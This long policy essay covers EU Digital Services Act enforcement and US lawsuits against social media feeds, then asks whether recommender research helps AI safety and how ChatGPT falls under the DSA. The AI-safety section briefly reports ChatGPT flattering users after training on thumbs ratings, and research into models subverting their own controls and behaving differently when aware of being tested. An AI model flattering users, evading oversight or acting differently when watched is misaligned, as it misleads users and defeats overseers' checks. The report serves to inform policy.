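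No major platform has to let users choose an outside provider to rank their feeds. The ACCESS Act, a US bill first introduced in 2019, would have made the largest platforms let users appoint an outside agent to manage their interactions, content and settings, but Congress didn't pass it. Stray and colleagues showed that outside ranking is technically possible on Facebook, Reddit and X, and that it can slightly reduce hostility between parties. But they assigned rankings at random, and if people chose for themselves, some would pick a provider that promised more outrage at the other side.

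A reluctant platform could obstruct competing feeds in many ways. It could send them only the 100 posts its own model ranked highest, so a user stuck in a rabbit hole would see the same posts in a different order. It could also withhold the survey data that a good ranking needs, or respond so slowly that the outside feed seems broken. An access law would therefore have to cover which posts competitors can choose from, the data about each post and the response time.

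Privacy is harder to solve. A ranker needs some information about the user, and a feed contains posts by friends who never agreed to share them with an outside company. The provider could send its ranking model to run on the platform's servers, where it could process the posts but not copy them. Someone would also have to pay for the service, and a provider that relied on advertising would soon have the same reasons as the platform to keep people scrolling.

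### Judging a feed by its long-term value

The rules above mostly forbid or require particular features. An expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposed a broader test in *Better Feeds* (2025). It wants platforms to optimise for long-term user value, meaning outcomes that match people's deliberate, forward-looking preferences. Users would get a choice of recommenders, including at least one built for long-term value, and minors would get that one by default. Platforms would also disclose their ranking signals and weights, and run long-term experiments to learn how design changes affect people.

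In such an experiment, called a holdout, the platform keeps a random group of users on the old version for months while everyone else gets the new one. Ordinary product tests often end after a few weeks, when a change that makes people scroll more looks like a success. A holdout can show whether people later regret the extra scrolling or leave the platform.

Critics reply that nobody can measure long-term value, and no single number can, but a regulator usually needs to know only whether a change made things better or worse. To find out, a platform could ask users with and without the change the same questions after six months, such as whether their time on the app was well spent and whether they lost sleep because of it. If viewing time rose by 3% while the share of people who called their time well spent fell, the platform would have to explain why it kept the change.

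A large platform could run a survey of this size. Detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 answers per group. If 5% of users respond, the platform would need to ask about 1.6 million people in total, or roughly 1% of TikTok's EU users. Nonresponse is a bigger worry than sample size, because people who have deleted the app in disgust won't see the survey. The platform should also email them and report how many people in each group quit.

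Companies will try to game any such measure. A company could ask its question just after a user has laughed at a video, so the regulator should set the wording and choose the moment at random. Article 10 of the KIDS Act would provide a legal basis for this in the EU, since it would require recommenders for minors to include metrics for quality, safety and mental health.

Holdouts also raise an ethical problem. Martin describes how 16-year-old Chase Nasca killed himself in February 2022 after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal TikTok review reported by Bloomberg, he had been in a control group of about 10% of users from whom the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Nobody can know whether the changes would have saved him. A long holdout is reasonable for an ordinary ranking change, when the company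 doesn't know which version is better for people. A safeguard against runs of suicide videos should go to every minor at once, and the company can judge its effect by comparing what minors saw before and after.

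## Enforcing the rules through regulators and courts

By early December 2026, the European Commission had fined three companies a total of €870 million under the DSA, but none for how a social media feed ranks posts. Its cases against the feeds of TikTok, Facebook and Instagram had reached only preliminary findings, which are formal but provisional views that a platform has broken the law. American states sued and won up to $17 billion and a list of design changes from Meta, in a settlement that hardly addresses how its feeds rank posts.

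### How a DSA case proceeds

A case usually begins with written questions. The European Commission analysed TikTok's first risk assessment and its replies to questions about illegal content, minors and data access before opening formal proceedings against the company on 19 February 2024 (*Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act*, 2024). Opening proceedings, which is not a finding of guilt, allows the Commission to order interim measures, accept commitments or decide that the company has broken the law (European Commission, 2024).

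The Commission can also order a company to keep records. It gave TikTok such an order in December 2024, over the Romanian elections, and X another a month later. Without an order, the ranking weights and test results from the period under investigation could be lost before anyone asks for them.

After a preliminary finding, the company may read the Commission's file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. Otherwise the Commission may issue a decision with a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, depending on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach. Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to Newsday, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion.

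A company that has failed to assess or reduce systemic risks must write an action plan, because a fine alone doesn't repair the service. AliExpress, the Chinese-owned shop that the Commission fined in July 2026, had three months to submit one. The board then has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission has another month to decide on the plan and set a deadline for carrying it out, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*. A company that still doesn't comply risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about $28 million for Meta. Companies can also go to court, as AliExpress plans to do (DW).

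### Years before a decision

The DSA sets no deadline for the European Commission to finish a case. The dates below come from the Commission's list of enforcement actions, with the number of months since each case opened in brackets.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary finding | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, checkmarks and transparency | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 (7) | 5 December 2025 (24) |
| AliExpress, illegal products | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 (15) | 20 July 2026 (28) |
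| Temu, illegal products | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 (9) | 28 May 2026 (19) |
| TikTok, addictive design | 19 February 2024 | 6 February 2026 (24) | None yet |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | 19 February 2024 | 6 November 2026 (33) | None yet |
| Facebook and Instagram, addictive design | 16 May 2024 | 10 July 2026 (26) | None yet |

In the three finished cases, the fine came 10 to 17 months after the preliminary finding. X and Temu then needed another five to seven months to get an action plan accepted. At that pace, the Commission would decide on TikTok's rabbit holes between September 2027 and April 2028, and a child who was 13 when the case opened would be at least 17 before TikTok had to carry out its plan.

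Companies could shorten these cases by offering commitments. TikTok and Meta have each ended part of a case that way, about 7 and 13 months after the preliminary findings. But those parts concerned advertising records and complaint forms, which cost a company much less to change than its main feed.

Cases about feeds are slower partly because they are harder to prove. An inspector can buy a toy and test whether it is dangerous, but to show that a feed is dangerous, the Commission had to examine TikTok's internal documents and thousands of videos that were harmless on their own. It also has to expect a company with this much at stake to appeal, so it probably spends some of the extra time building a stronger case.

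The Commission can act much faster against a new feature. SCL's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok regarding Tiktok Lite* (2024) describes a rewards programme in the TikTok Lite app in France and Spain. Adults earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for gift cards. The Commission opened a case on 22 April 2024 and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards within two days, and its commitment to withdraw them became binding on 5 August, 105 days after the case opened.

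The rewards were new and easy to separate from the rest of the service, whereas endless scrolling is central to it. The Commission's list includes no other case in which it announced interim measures. The Commission would do better to use such measures in a risky feature's first weeks than to wait until hundreds of millions of people and the company's revenue depend on the feature.

### What the fines and commitments changed

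| Date | Company | Outcome | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | TikTok | Commitments | Withdrawing the TikTok Lite rewards |
| June 2025 | AliExpress | Commitments | Illegal products, complaints, and transparency about advertising and recommendations |
| December 2025 | X | €120 million fine | Misleading blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to public data |
| December 2025 | TikTok | Commitments | Advertising records |
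| May 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine | Illegal products |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine | Illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products |
| November 2026 | Meta | Commitments | Reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions |

None of these outcomes required a company to change how a social media feed ranks posts. The TikTok Lite case came closest because it ended a payment for scrolling, but it didn't change how the videos were ranked. The X decision concerned what a checkmark leads users to believe about an account, not any ranking advantage it brings. Meta's latest commitments, which it must carry out within four months, make it easier for users to report posts and appeal (the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

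The AliExpress case is still a useful precedent for feeds, because feeds fall under the same duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. In the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, says that "scale is not an excuse". Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026) concludes that platforms will need robust evidence and meaningful metrics to show that their measures work. Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that the Commission treated the newness of the DSA as a mitigating factor when it set the fine, so future fines may be larger.

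The Commission has more open cases about recommenders. In January 2026 it began investigating X's recommender and its chatbot, Grok. Since December 2024 the Commission has been examining whether coordinated accounts manipulated TikTok's recommender during the Romanian presidential election (SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024)). Officials told reporters that the November finding on TikTok was the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based ranking and, as far as they knew, the first anywhere (Martin).

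The Commission's legal basis for requiring a redesign is untested. The law firm Slaughter and May questions whether the Commission can make a platform redesign itself on such a vague basis, and argues that it should have waited for the Digital Fairness Act. But Article 35 of the DSA allows for changes to a service's design and recommender, and the preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addiction. A court will probably accept that endless scrolling can be a systemic risk. The Commission's case would be weaker if it insisted on one remedy, such as dropping viewing time from the ranking, because Article 35 leaves companies some choice among effective measures.

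### Staff, money and pressure from Washington

The Commission aimed to have about 200 people working on the DSA by the end of 2025. That is an average of about seven for each of the 28 services on its list, to cover problems ranging from counterfeit toys to election interference. The largest platforms pay for this supervision through an annual fee, which the law caps at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income. The first year's fees came to about €45 million. Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission had calculated them, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that it had used the wrong legal procedure. The court left the fees in place while the Commission corrected this.

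A team of this size has to be selective. YouTube, for example, has more EU users than any other service on the list. By 6 November 2026, the Commission had sent it five requests for information but had not opened formal proceedings.

The Trump administration regards the DSA as censorship and a barrier to trade. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. That December, weeks after the X fine, the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA, from entering the United States. It also barred four people who work for European and British groups that oppose online hate and disinformation.

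Outsiders can't easily tell whether the pressure has worked. The Commission has fined two Chinese-owned shops €750 million and one American company, X, €120 million. That looks like caution towards Washington, but it may also reflect that unsafe products are easier to prove than harmful feeds. The Commission also opened its investigation of X's recommender seven weeks after fining the company, and has since issued three preliminary findings against Meta. The amount and timing of any fine on Meta will be better evidence. Most American states have now sued Meta over many of the same features, which makes it harder to call feed rules an attack on American business.

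### Suing over the design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Her lawyers argued that the companies had designed their products carelessly, which let the lawyers focus on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling rather than on what other people had posted.

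A jury in such a case decides whether a product was a substantial cause of one person's illness, and it can consider her medical history and the company's internal documents. The verdict is therefore compatible with experiments that found no average effect on adults' well-being, and it doesn't show an average effect on teenagers. It awarded money but didn't order any change to a feed. Its main influence is on the thousands of similar suits, because companies now have to plan for possibly losing those too.

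State attorneys general can ask for design changes as well as money. A large group of them sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had designed its apps to encourage compulsive use, collected data from children under 13 and misled families about the risks. A trial involving four of the states began in August 2026, and Meta settled in the second week (Calvert, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). The settlement covers 47 states, Washington, D.C. and three territories (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc*, 2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

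The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) puts the settlement total at $17.1 billion. Meta may pay it over ten years, an average of $1.7 billion a year, which is less than 1% of its 2025 revenue. The total is still about 27 times the largest DSA fine.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the design terms. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, and offer teenagers a feed without personalisation. An independent auditor will report to the states. According to EPIC, a privacy group, teenagers will also be able to turn off autoplay, and parents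 can make either that setting or the unpersonalised feed the default. Parental control matters because few teenagers would choose the duller feed themselves.

Under one term, Meta's daily limit drops to one hour and its night block expands to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other platforms agree to similar terms. Tying the stricter limits to other platforms' agreement makes teenagers less likely to leave Instagram for a less restricted app. It also gives Meta a reason to want its rivals bound, and Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

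TikTok accepted similar terms in Alabama a month later, just before a trial. Huamani (2026), in *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*, reports that the company will pay the state $100 million, and up to $183.8 million more if enough other states settle. Teenagers there will get an optional non-personalised feed, a two-hour daily limit, a night block and prompts to pause after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use. The average visit is just long enough to trigger the first prompt. The daily limit would cut 17 minutes for someone with average use of 137 minutes a day, and two hours for someone who scrolls for four.

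Neither company has announced changes to its ranking weights as part of these settlements. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta will still make its money by holding young people's attention. EPIC calls the terms an improvement but notes that most of them match existing state laws or features Meta already claimed to offer. Both criticisms are fair, but a time limit can help even if the ranking doesn't improve. If the harm is lost sleep, closing the app at midnight is probably more useful than recommending better videos.

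### Free speech and platform immunity

American lawmakers can't simply copy the DSA, because the First Amendment limits how government may regulate feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts by its own standards, as a newspaper editor does. A state can't override those choices to get what it sees as a better balance of opinions.

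The court left open whether the same protection covers algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". A feed ranked only by engagement may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that also demotes insults or promotes reliable news. This gives companies an incentive to stress their editorial standards in court, even if their feeds rank posts mostly by viewing time.

Demoting hostile political posts has the best experimental support of any ranking change, but a law requiring it would depend on what the posts say, and courts usually strike down such laws. A law against ranking minors' feeds by viewing time would have a better chance of surviving in court because it would apply whatever the videos show.

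California's parental-consent law, SB 976, has mostly survived so far. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to block the law's feed rule because NetChoice, the platforms' trade association, had not shown that the rule was unconstitutional in most of its applications. The judges thought its constitutionality could vary by algorithm. They did block a rule on hiding like counts from minors, but Meta has now agreed to hide them anyway in a settlement with the states.

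Companies have another defence in Section 230, a 1996 law under which a platform can't be treated as the publisher of what its users post. Courts disagree about whether this covers recommendations:

- In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that recommending users' posts is part of publishing them, so Facebook was immune.
- In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court had a chance to settle the question and declined.
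- In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a court in Philadelphia let a mother sue after her 10-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. Relying on *Moody*, it reasoned that recommendations are TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect.
- In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a court in Virginia sided with the platform again.

Under the *Anderson* reasoning, a company whose feed is its own speech would gain constitutional protection from regulation but lose immunity from lawsuits. Other courts don't see a conflict between the two protections, since a newspaper's choice of letters to print is both expression and publishing.

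This uncertainty helps explain why plaintiffs sue over notifications, age checks and missing warnings. In 2023, the federal judge who later oversaw the Meta trial ruled in related suits by families that Section 230 barred claims about algorithms that promote addictive use. The judge let claims about weak parental controls and age checks continue. Lawyers who follow that ruling will leave ranking algorithms out of their cases, so any settlements will probably leave them out too.

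### Europe and the United States compared

| | DSA enforcement | American lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 24 to 33 months from opening a case to a finding on design, with no final decision yet | About 34 months from the states' suit to Meta's settlement, and less than 21 in Alabama |
| Precision | Can name a ranking signal, such as viewing time | Mostly limits on time and notifications, and an optional feed |
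| Cost | Platforms pay the supervisor through an annual fee | States and law firms pay for years of litigation and recover money if they win or settle |
| Evidence of changed feeds | None for ranking | None for ranking. Meta's optional feed is due in late December 2026 |

The speeds aren't fully comparable, because both the Commission and the states investigated before the dates from which their cases are timed. The American suits still produced enforceable deadlines first. All of Meta's deadlines run from 27 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, while no European deadline for a safer feed exists yet. But the settlement ended the case before the court could rule on whether the features were harmful. A DSA decision would have to give reasons, which other regulators could use and judges could review.

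Someone who wants a particular signal removed from the ranking should therefore work on the European cases, where an expert could help the Commission specify a remedy and a way to test it. The best place for this is the action plan, which could require TikTok to report each month how many minors saw, for example, more than 20 videos in a row about sadness or dieting. Without such a requirement, the company could change a weight and show the Commission the new value, while minors still saw just as many of these videos in a row.

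Private suits in Europe can be faster than either route when the rule is clear. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, used urgent proceedings to win the Amsterdam order against Meta over users' choice of feed, without having to wait for the Commission. The order didn't change the personalised ranking.

Researchers could also use the Alabama settlement to study what happens when friends face limits together, which trials of scattered volunteers can't reproduce. The changes apply to teenagers in one state, so researchers could compare their sleep, mood and time online with those of teenagers in Mississippi and Georgia, before and after the changes begin. One state is a small sample, and the comparison would test a package of limits rather than the ranking. Researchers would also need to collect their first measurements quickly, because the extra $183.8 million gives Alabama a reason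 to want its neighbours to settle too.

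## Whether this work also reduces risks from advanced AI

Most people who work on AI safety worry about systems far more capable than a video feed, which might pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction. Improving TikTok's recommendations wouldn't stop such a system, but some effective altruists have argued that work on recommenders would help indirectly. They argue that researchers could use feeds to practise teaching human values to machines, that better feeds could inform the public and so might lead politicians to make wiser decisions about AI, and that governments could reuse the laws and skills they develop for platforms when they oversee AI developers.

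### Recommenders as a test bed for human values

The technical argument comes from Vendrov and Nixon, who published it in 2019. It has three premises:

1. Recommenders share technical problems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.
2. Recommenders are a better place to study those problems than the alternatives.
3. The solutions will still work on far more capable systems.

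To support the first premise, Vendrov and Nixon name five problems that recommenders raise and AGI would raise too. A recommender has to withstand manipulation, and intelligence agencies and marketers constantly attack the big ones with more resources than any company's own testers have. It has to infer what people value from what they write. It has to learn from a limited number of careful human judgements, for instance by choosing which examples a person should label. It has to explain its choices and check what users meant. Finally, its designers have to understand how people, with their biases and limited attention, supervise a machine.

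The second premise was persuasive in 2019. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, often tested ideas in gridworlds, where a simulated agent moves around a small board, or in MuJoCo, a physics simulator for simple robots. A machine could learn little in either about a goal such as spending more time with friends. Recommenders had billions of users and, in Vendrov and Nixon's view, the largest datasets of real human decisions.

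Language models have since taken over most of that role. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU. People tell a chatbot their goals in sentences, correct it when it misunderstands, and try to trick it into breaking its rules. Vendrov and Nixon imagined a recommender that would accept a goal such as getting into college and adjust its suggestions. People can now type that goal into a chatbot. Researchers can therefore study these problems directly in the kind of system that worries them, instead of using a stand-in.

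Recommenders keep two advantages for practising alignment. Platforms have years of records on the same people, so they can check whether someone who asked to see fewer arguments was still glad of it six months later. Recommenders also serve millions of people who change what they post whenever the ranking changes. One reader of the essay thought this might make recommenders even harder to align than AGI, and so ideal for practice.

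Engagement ranking also shows what can go wrong when AI is trained on approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and said that a new training signal from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. An engineer who worked on recommender systems would have recognised the problem. But researchers now have an example from a chatbot, which makes the one from feeds less valuable.

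The third premise is the weakest. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to Vendrov and Nixon that alignment is about systems that act deliberately and make plans in new situations, which recommenders don't do. Vendrov answered that a small but growing share of recommenders use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) and can carry out new sequences of actions towards an objective. Facebook, for example, had tried using it to decide when to send notifications. Shah doubted that this amounted to planning. He thought it more accurate to say that reinforcement learning systems, with a few possible exceptions such as the game-playing system AlphaZero, repeat what has worked before.

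X's published feed algorithm supports Shah's view, since it ranks posts by a weighted sum of predictions and does no planning about how showing a post today could change a user's habits next month. A recommender trained to maximise viewing over many months might come closer to such planning, and would deserve study.

Safety researchers now also study behaviour that has no obvious counterpart in recommendation algorithms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project at OpenAI to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect this from their reasoning. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of being tested affects how they behave, whereas a model that scores videos for a feed has no such awareness.

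Shah concluded that people who mainly want to make AGI safe should do whatever seems best for that, which he expected would not be recommender work. He added that the two fields need much the same skills, so personal fit rarely changes which one to choose. The spread of language models has strengthened the case for his advice. The main exceptions are people who already work at a platform, because they can run long experiments that nobody else can. Another reader suggested that these employees favour methods designed to scale, such as iterated amplification, in which a person and an AI assistant repeatedly work together to train a better assistant. Vendrov thought this was well worth trying.

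### Measuring whether a recommender is aligned

In the same discussion, an engineer who works on Netflix's recommender raised the more basic problem of not knowing what it would mean for the system to be "aligned", because nobody had explained how to measure it. Users surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to a random list, so by that standard the system was already aligned. Without a stricter standard, nobody could tell whether the work was making progress.

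One reader disputed even the comparison with a random list. This reader had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than the reader wanted, and proposed a minimal test of whether users are better off with the recommender than without it. Another reader suggested surveys and experiments. For example, Netflix could give less weight to ratings from late in a viewing session, then see whether people more often search for something to watch instead of letting autoplay choose.

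The engineer agreed that people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows. But few users rate anything, and most ignore the settings. If following stated preferences made more people cancel, it would be unclear what they had really wanted. The engineer also argued that because Netflix earns money from subscriptions, not viewing time, its interests should in theory match its customers'.

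Subscriptions are a better measure than viewing time, but people may keep paying for a service they wish they used less. Long holdout experiments, combined with surveys on whether people felt their time was well spent, would measure benefit better. AI developers need the same kind of measure, since a person who talks to a chatbot every day for six months may or may not be better off for it. Methods for measuring long-term benefit are probably the most useful thing recommender research can still offer AI developers.

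### Changes that could backfire

Shah also doubted that Vendrov and Nixon had shown there was a problem to solve. They had supported their claims of harm with four links. Two were to news articles, which Shah ignores on principle. The third was to a paper on what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and the fourth was to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, whose findings could just as easily be due to email. Vendrov came to agree, and in October 2021 the essay gained a note calling the evidence of concrete harm "quite weak and speculative" but saying the main argument did not strongly depend on it. Later experiments have shown that ranking has a small effect on hostility between parties, but Shah's criticism still applies to most of the other alleged harms.

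If nobody knows what is wrong, Shah argued, nobody can tell whether a given change will help or hurt, so its expected value is low. Vendrov replied that some reforms would very probably do good even if recommenders weren't causing any particular problem. Shah then imagined how each could go wrong:

| Reform | How it could backfire |
|---|---|
| Rank by people's considered judgement, after the fact | With too few examples, the system could misjudge unfamiliar posts and promote ones that encourage suicide. With unrepresentative examples, it could hide "mindless fun" from people who want it. If people judge their own fun too harshly, the feed could become so dull that they leave. |
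| Let users say what they want in ordinary language | People could ask for evidence that the other side is terrible, and get plenty. |
| Open the system to researchers | Researchers could find biases, and the bad publicity could force the company to drop its recommender. |

The last of these fears looks exaggerated. Researchers have traced X's code and repeatedly audited TikTok, but both companies still rank their feeds. A company could catch many of the failures in the first row by testing the new ranking on a small share of users first. The danger in the second row is harder to dismiss, because the system would be doing what users asked.

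Even when people know the direction of an effect, they can disagree about whether it is an improvement. The rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge slightly reduced hostility, but participants also reported slightly worse experiences. One reader suggested letting mini-publics, small groups of citizens who deliberate together, decide what a recommender should aim for. Shah thought this could help, but the system would still have to predict the group's verdict on posts it had never seen. An attractive goal such as bridging divides could also push out political news and leave people ignorant. There was no sign of that in the challenge, though it lasted only a few months.

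Shah also asked why altruists should expect to do better than the companies' own staff. Altruists probably won't do better where a company's interests match its users', but they can add more where those interests conflict, for instance when a change increases viewing time that people later regret.

Vendrov and Nixon worried that if this work made feeds helpful and transparent, people might come to trust AI in general and hand it more decisions, even though the methods that worked on feeds might fail on more capable systems. Today, a pleasant chatbot seems more likely than a pleasant feed to create this false confidence.

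They also warned about dual use, because a system that can reduce anger can also increase it. Piccardi and colleagues later used one method of identifying hostile posts to both raise and lower partisan hostility. A government that could order platforms to demote hostile posts could use the same power against its critics. Vendrov and Nixon added that a partly aligned system might suppress justified anger, such as anger about a genocide.

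### From feeds to decisions about AI

The social argument is about how recommenders affect the public. Lê Nguyên Hoang is a co-founder of Tournesol, a non-profit that recommends YouTube videos based on volunteers' judgements. In 2020 he argued that aligned recommenders would help with almost every cause effective altruists care about. He suggested they could promote videos about long-term risks, teach people to think in probabilities and reward them for admitting mistakes. He also expected it to be easier to interest engineers and politicians in alignment through today's algorithms, and thought alignment might need hundreds of thousands of people.

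In 2024 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, described one way that bad feeds could lead to disaster:

bad recommenders → worse public understanding → misinformed politicians → catastrophic decisions about advanced AI

The evidence for the first link is mixed. Facebook's algorithm showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did, and none of the prosocial rankings measurably changed what people knew about the news. X's algorithm shifted political opinions, but that doesn't show it left people less informed. Hoang cites an experiment in which Facebook hid some emotional posts for a week and users' own posts changed in tone. The published effect was only about one word in a thousand. Hoang thinks a complete redesign would have a much larger effect over a longer period. That is possible, but the experiment didn't test it.

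Segerie also points out that democracies began to decline around 2012, as social media spread, though he concedes that the cause is hard to establish. He worries about "mute news", important stories that hardly anyone sees. His example is a UN climate report that came out around the time the footballer Lionel Messi moved to Paris, though a newspaper editor might well have given Messi the front page too.

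The second link is from the public to politicians. Politicians also learn from officials, advisers and lobbyists, so they can be well informed even when the public isn't. Recommendation algorithms more plausibly affect politicians by changing their incentives. Segerie cites leaked documents about a 2018 change to Facebook's ranking, which favoured divisive posts and so gave politicians a reason to take more extreme positions. No experiment has changed enough people's feeds to test this effect.

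The last link holds only if politicians make the decisive choices and better information would make those choices safer. But AI companies make many of the choices, and a well-informed leader might still speed up AI development for fear of a rival country. Segerie argues that feeds increase international tension and so make a race between countries more likely, but this again depends on effects that nobody has measured.

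Segerie called ignorance of AI risks among the public and policymakers a huge bottleneck. Policymakers have since begun to pay attention without any reform of the feeds, though better feeds might have brought this about sooner. By October 2026, AI companies had signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research's chief executive has also testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI.

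The argument also uses "aligned" in two senses. A feed that showed people what they would want on reflection might include more about gardening and no more about AI. A feed that promoted AI risk because its designers thought the subject important would reflect the designers' priorities, and a rival could use the same method to promote the opposite message. Anyone who only wants politicians to understand AI can brief them directly.

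Segerie's most hopeful example is Taiwan, which since 2014 has used tools such as Pol.is to find points of agreement in public debates. He sees Taiwan's democratic progress as strong evidence for this approach. Pol.is may have helped, but it is a consultation tool, not a feed, and one country's experience isn't enough to separate its effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

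Another reader of Vendrov and Nixon's essay objected that recommenders already do what their creators intended, so the problem is political rather than technical. If that is right, oversight may be the most useful thing to practise on platforms. According to the institutional argument, audits, data access and risk reports produce laws, trained people and precedents that governments can later use to oversee AI developers.

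ChatGPT is the first big test. The European Commission has given OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the Digital Services Act's duties for very large services (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT automatically selects which questions need a live web search and answers those with links. The Commission therefore called it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, and OpenAI did not contest this, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

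This is good evidence for the institutional argument. The EU adopted the DSA before ChatGPT's release, and the Commission could apply the DSA's audit and researcher-access rules to ChatGPT without waiting for a new law. Some of the same people will also do the work. *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (Law Society Gazette, 2026) reports that the Commission will supervise ChatGPT in cooperation with Coimisiún na Meán. The Commission was already investigating X's chatbot, Grok.

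But the designation may not cover most of what people do with ChatGPT. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that a request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have created a different problem, because platforms have some protection from liability for what their users post, and the label would have implied that a chatbot's answers are somebody else's content. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to assess the chat function's risks even if the designation doesn't cover it directly.

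Rules written for feeds also fit chatbots poorly. OpenAI has to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling, and users can turn off ChatGPT's memory of past sessions. But Olaizola Rosenblat points out that someone may reveal their job, illness and politics in a single conversation, and the answers will still draw on all of it.

Advertising raises a similar difficulty. Advertisers give OpenAI "context hints" about the conversations they want their ads to appear beside. The DSA requires a public record of how advertisers target groups of people, but OpenAI could argue that the hints describe conversations rather than people. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the Commission to state that OpenAI must disclose the hints. Otherwise, outsiders won't know whether a company can ask for its ads to appear beside a conversation in which someone describes symptoms.

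From January 2027, vetted researchers will in principle be able to request ChatGPT's internal data. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, is already using vetted access to study how Google's AI summaries affect news sites. Twelve days later, however, Weller said in a talk summarised by Bruns that regulators had approved no requests for such access, so AlgorithmWatch had probably applied but not yet received any data.

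The DSA's biggest gap on advanced AI risk is that it covers services the public uses, not models that OpenAI runs only inside the company. The law could still affect releases, because a very large service must assess risks before it launches features likely to have a critical impact. MLex reported before the designation that such a step might significantly affect how quickly OpenAI updates the models behind ChatGPT. A delay in Europe would give regulators time to ask questions, but would not stop OpenAI from using the model elsewhere.

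### The EU's rules for AI models

The EU also has a law written for AI, the AI Act. It requires developers of general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, test their models against attack, protect them from hackers and report serious incidents, according to Digital Watch's *EU AI Act begins as tech firms push back*. The strictest of these duties apply only to the most capable models. They cover some of what the DSA misses because they concern the model itself, not just services built on it.

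The AI Act's term "systemic risk" and its duty to assess and reduce such risks resemble the DSA. The same Commission proposed both laws, so some borrowing is likely, but the resemblance doesn't show that the AI Act would have been weaker without the DSA. The AI Act also omits two of the DSA's main tools, yearly audits by an outside firm and a right for researchers to access internal data. The Commission can instead evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

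The two laws also overlap. According to the AI Act's preamble, if a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, the DSA's risk process is presumed to satisfy the matching duties in the AI Act, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. OpenAI might therefore rely on its DSA assessment of ChatGPT for some of its AI Act duties. If that assessment is as vague as many of the platforms' have been, relying on it could weaken oversight of AI. People concerned about advanced AI therefore have a good reason to care about the quality of DSA risk reports.

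### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

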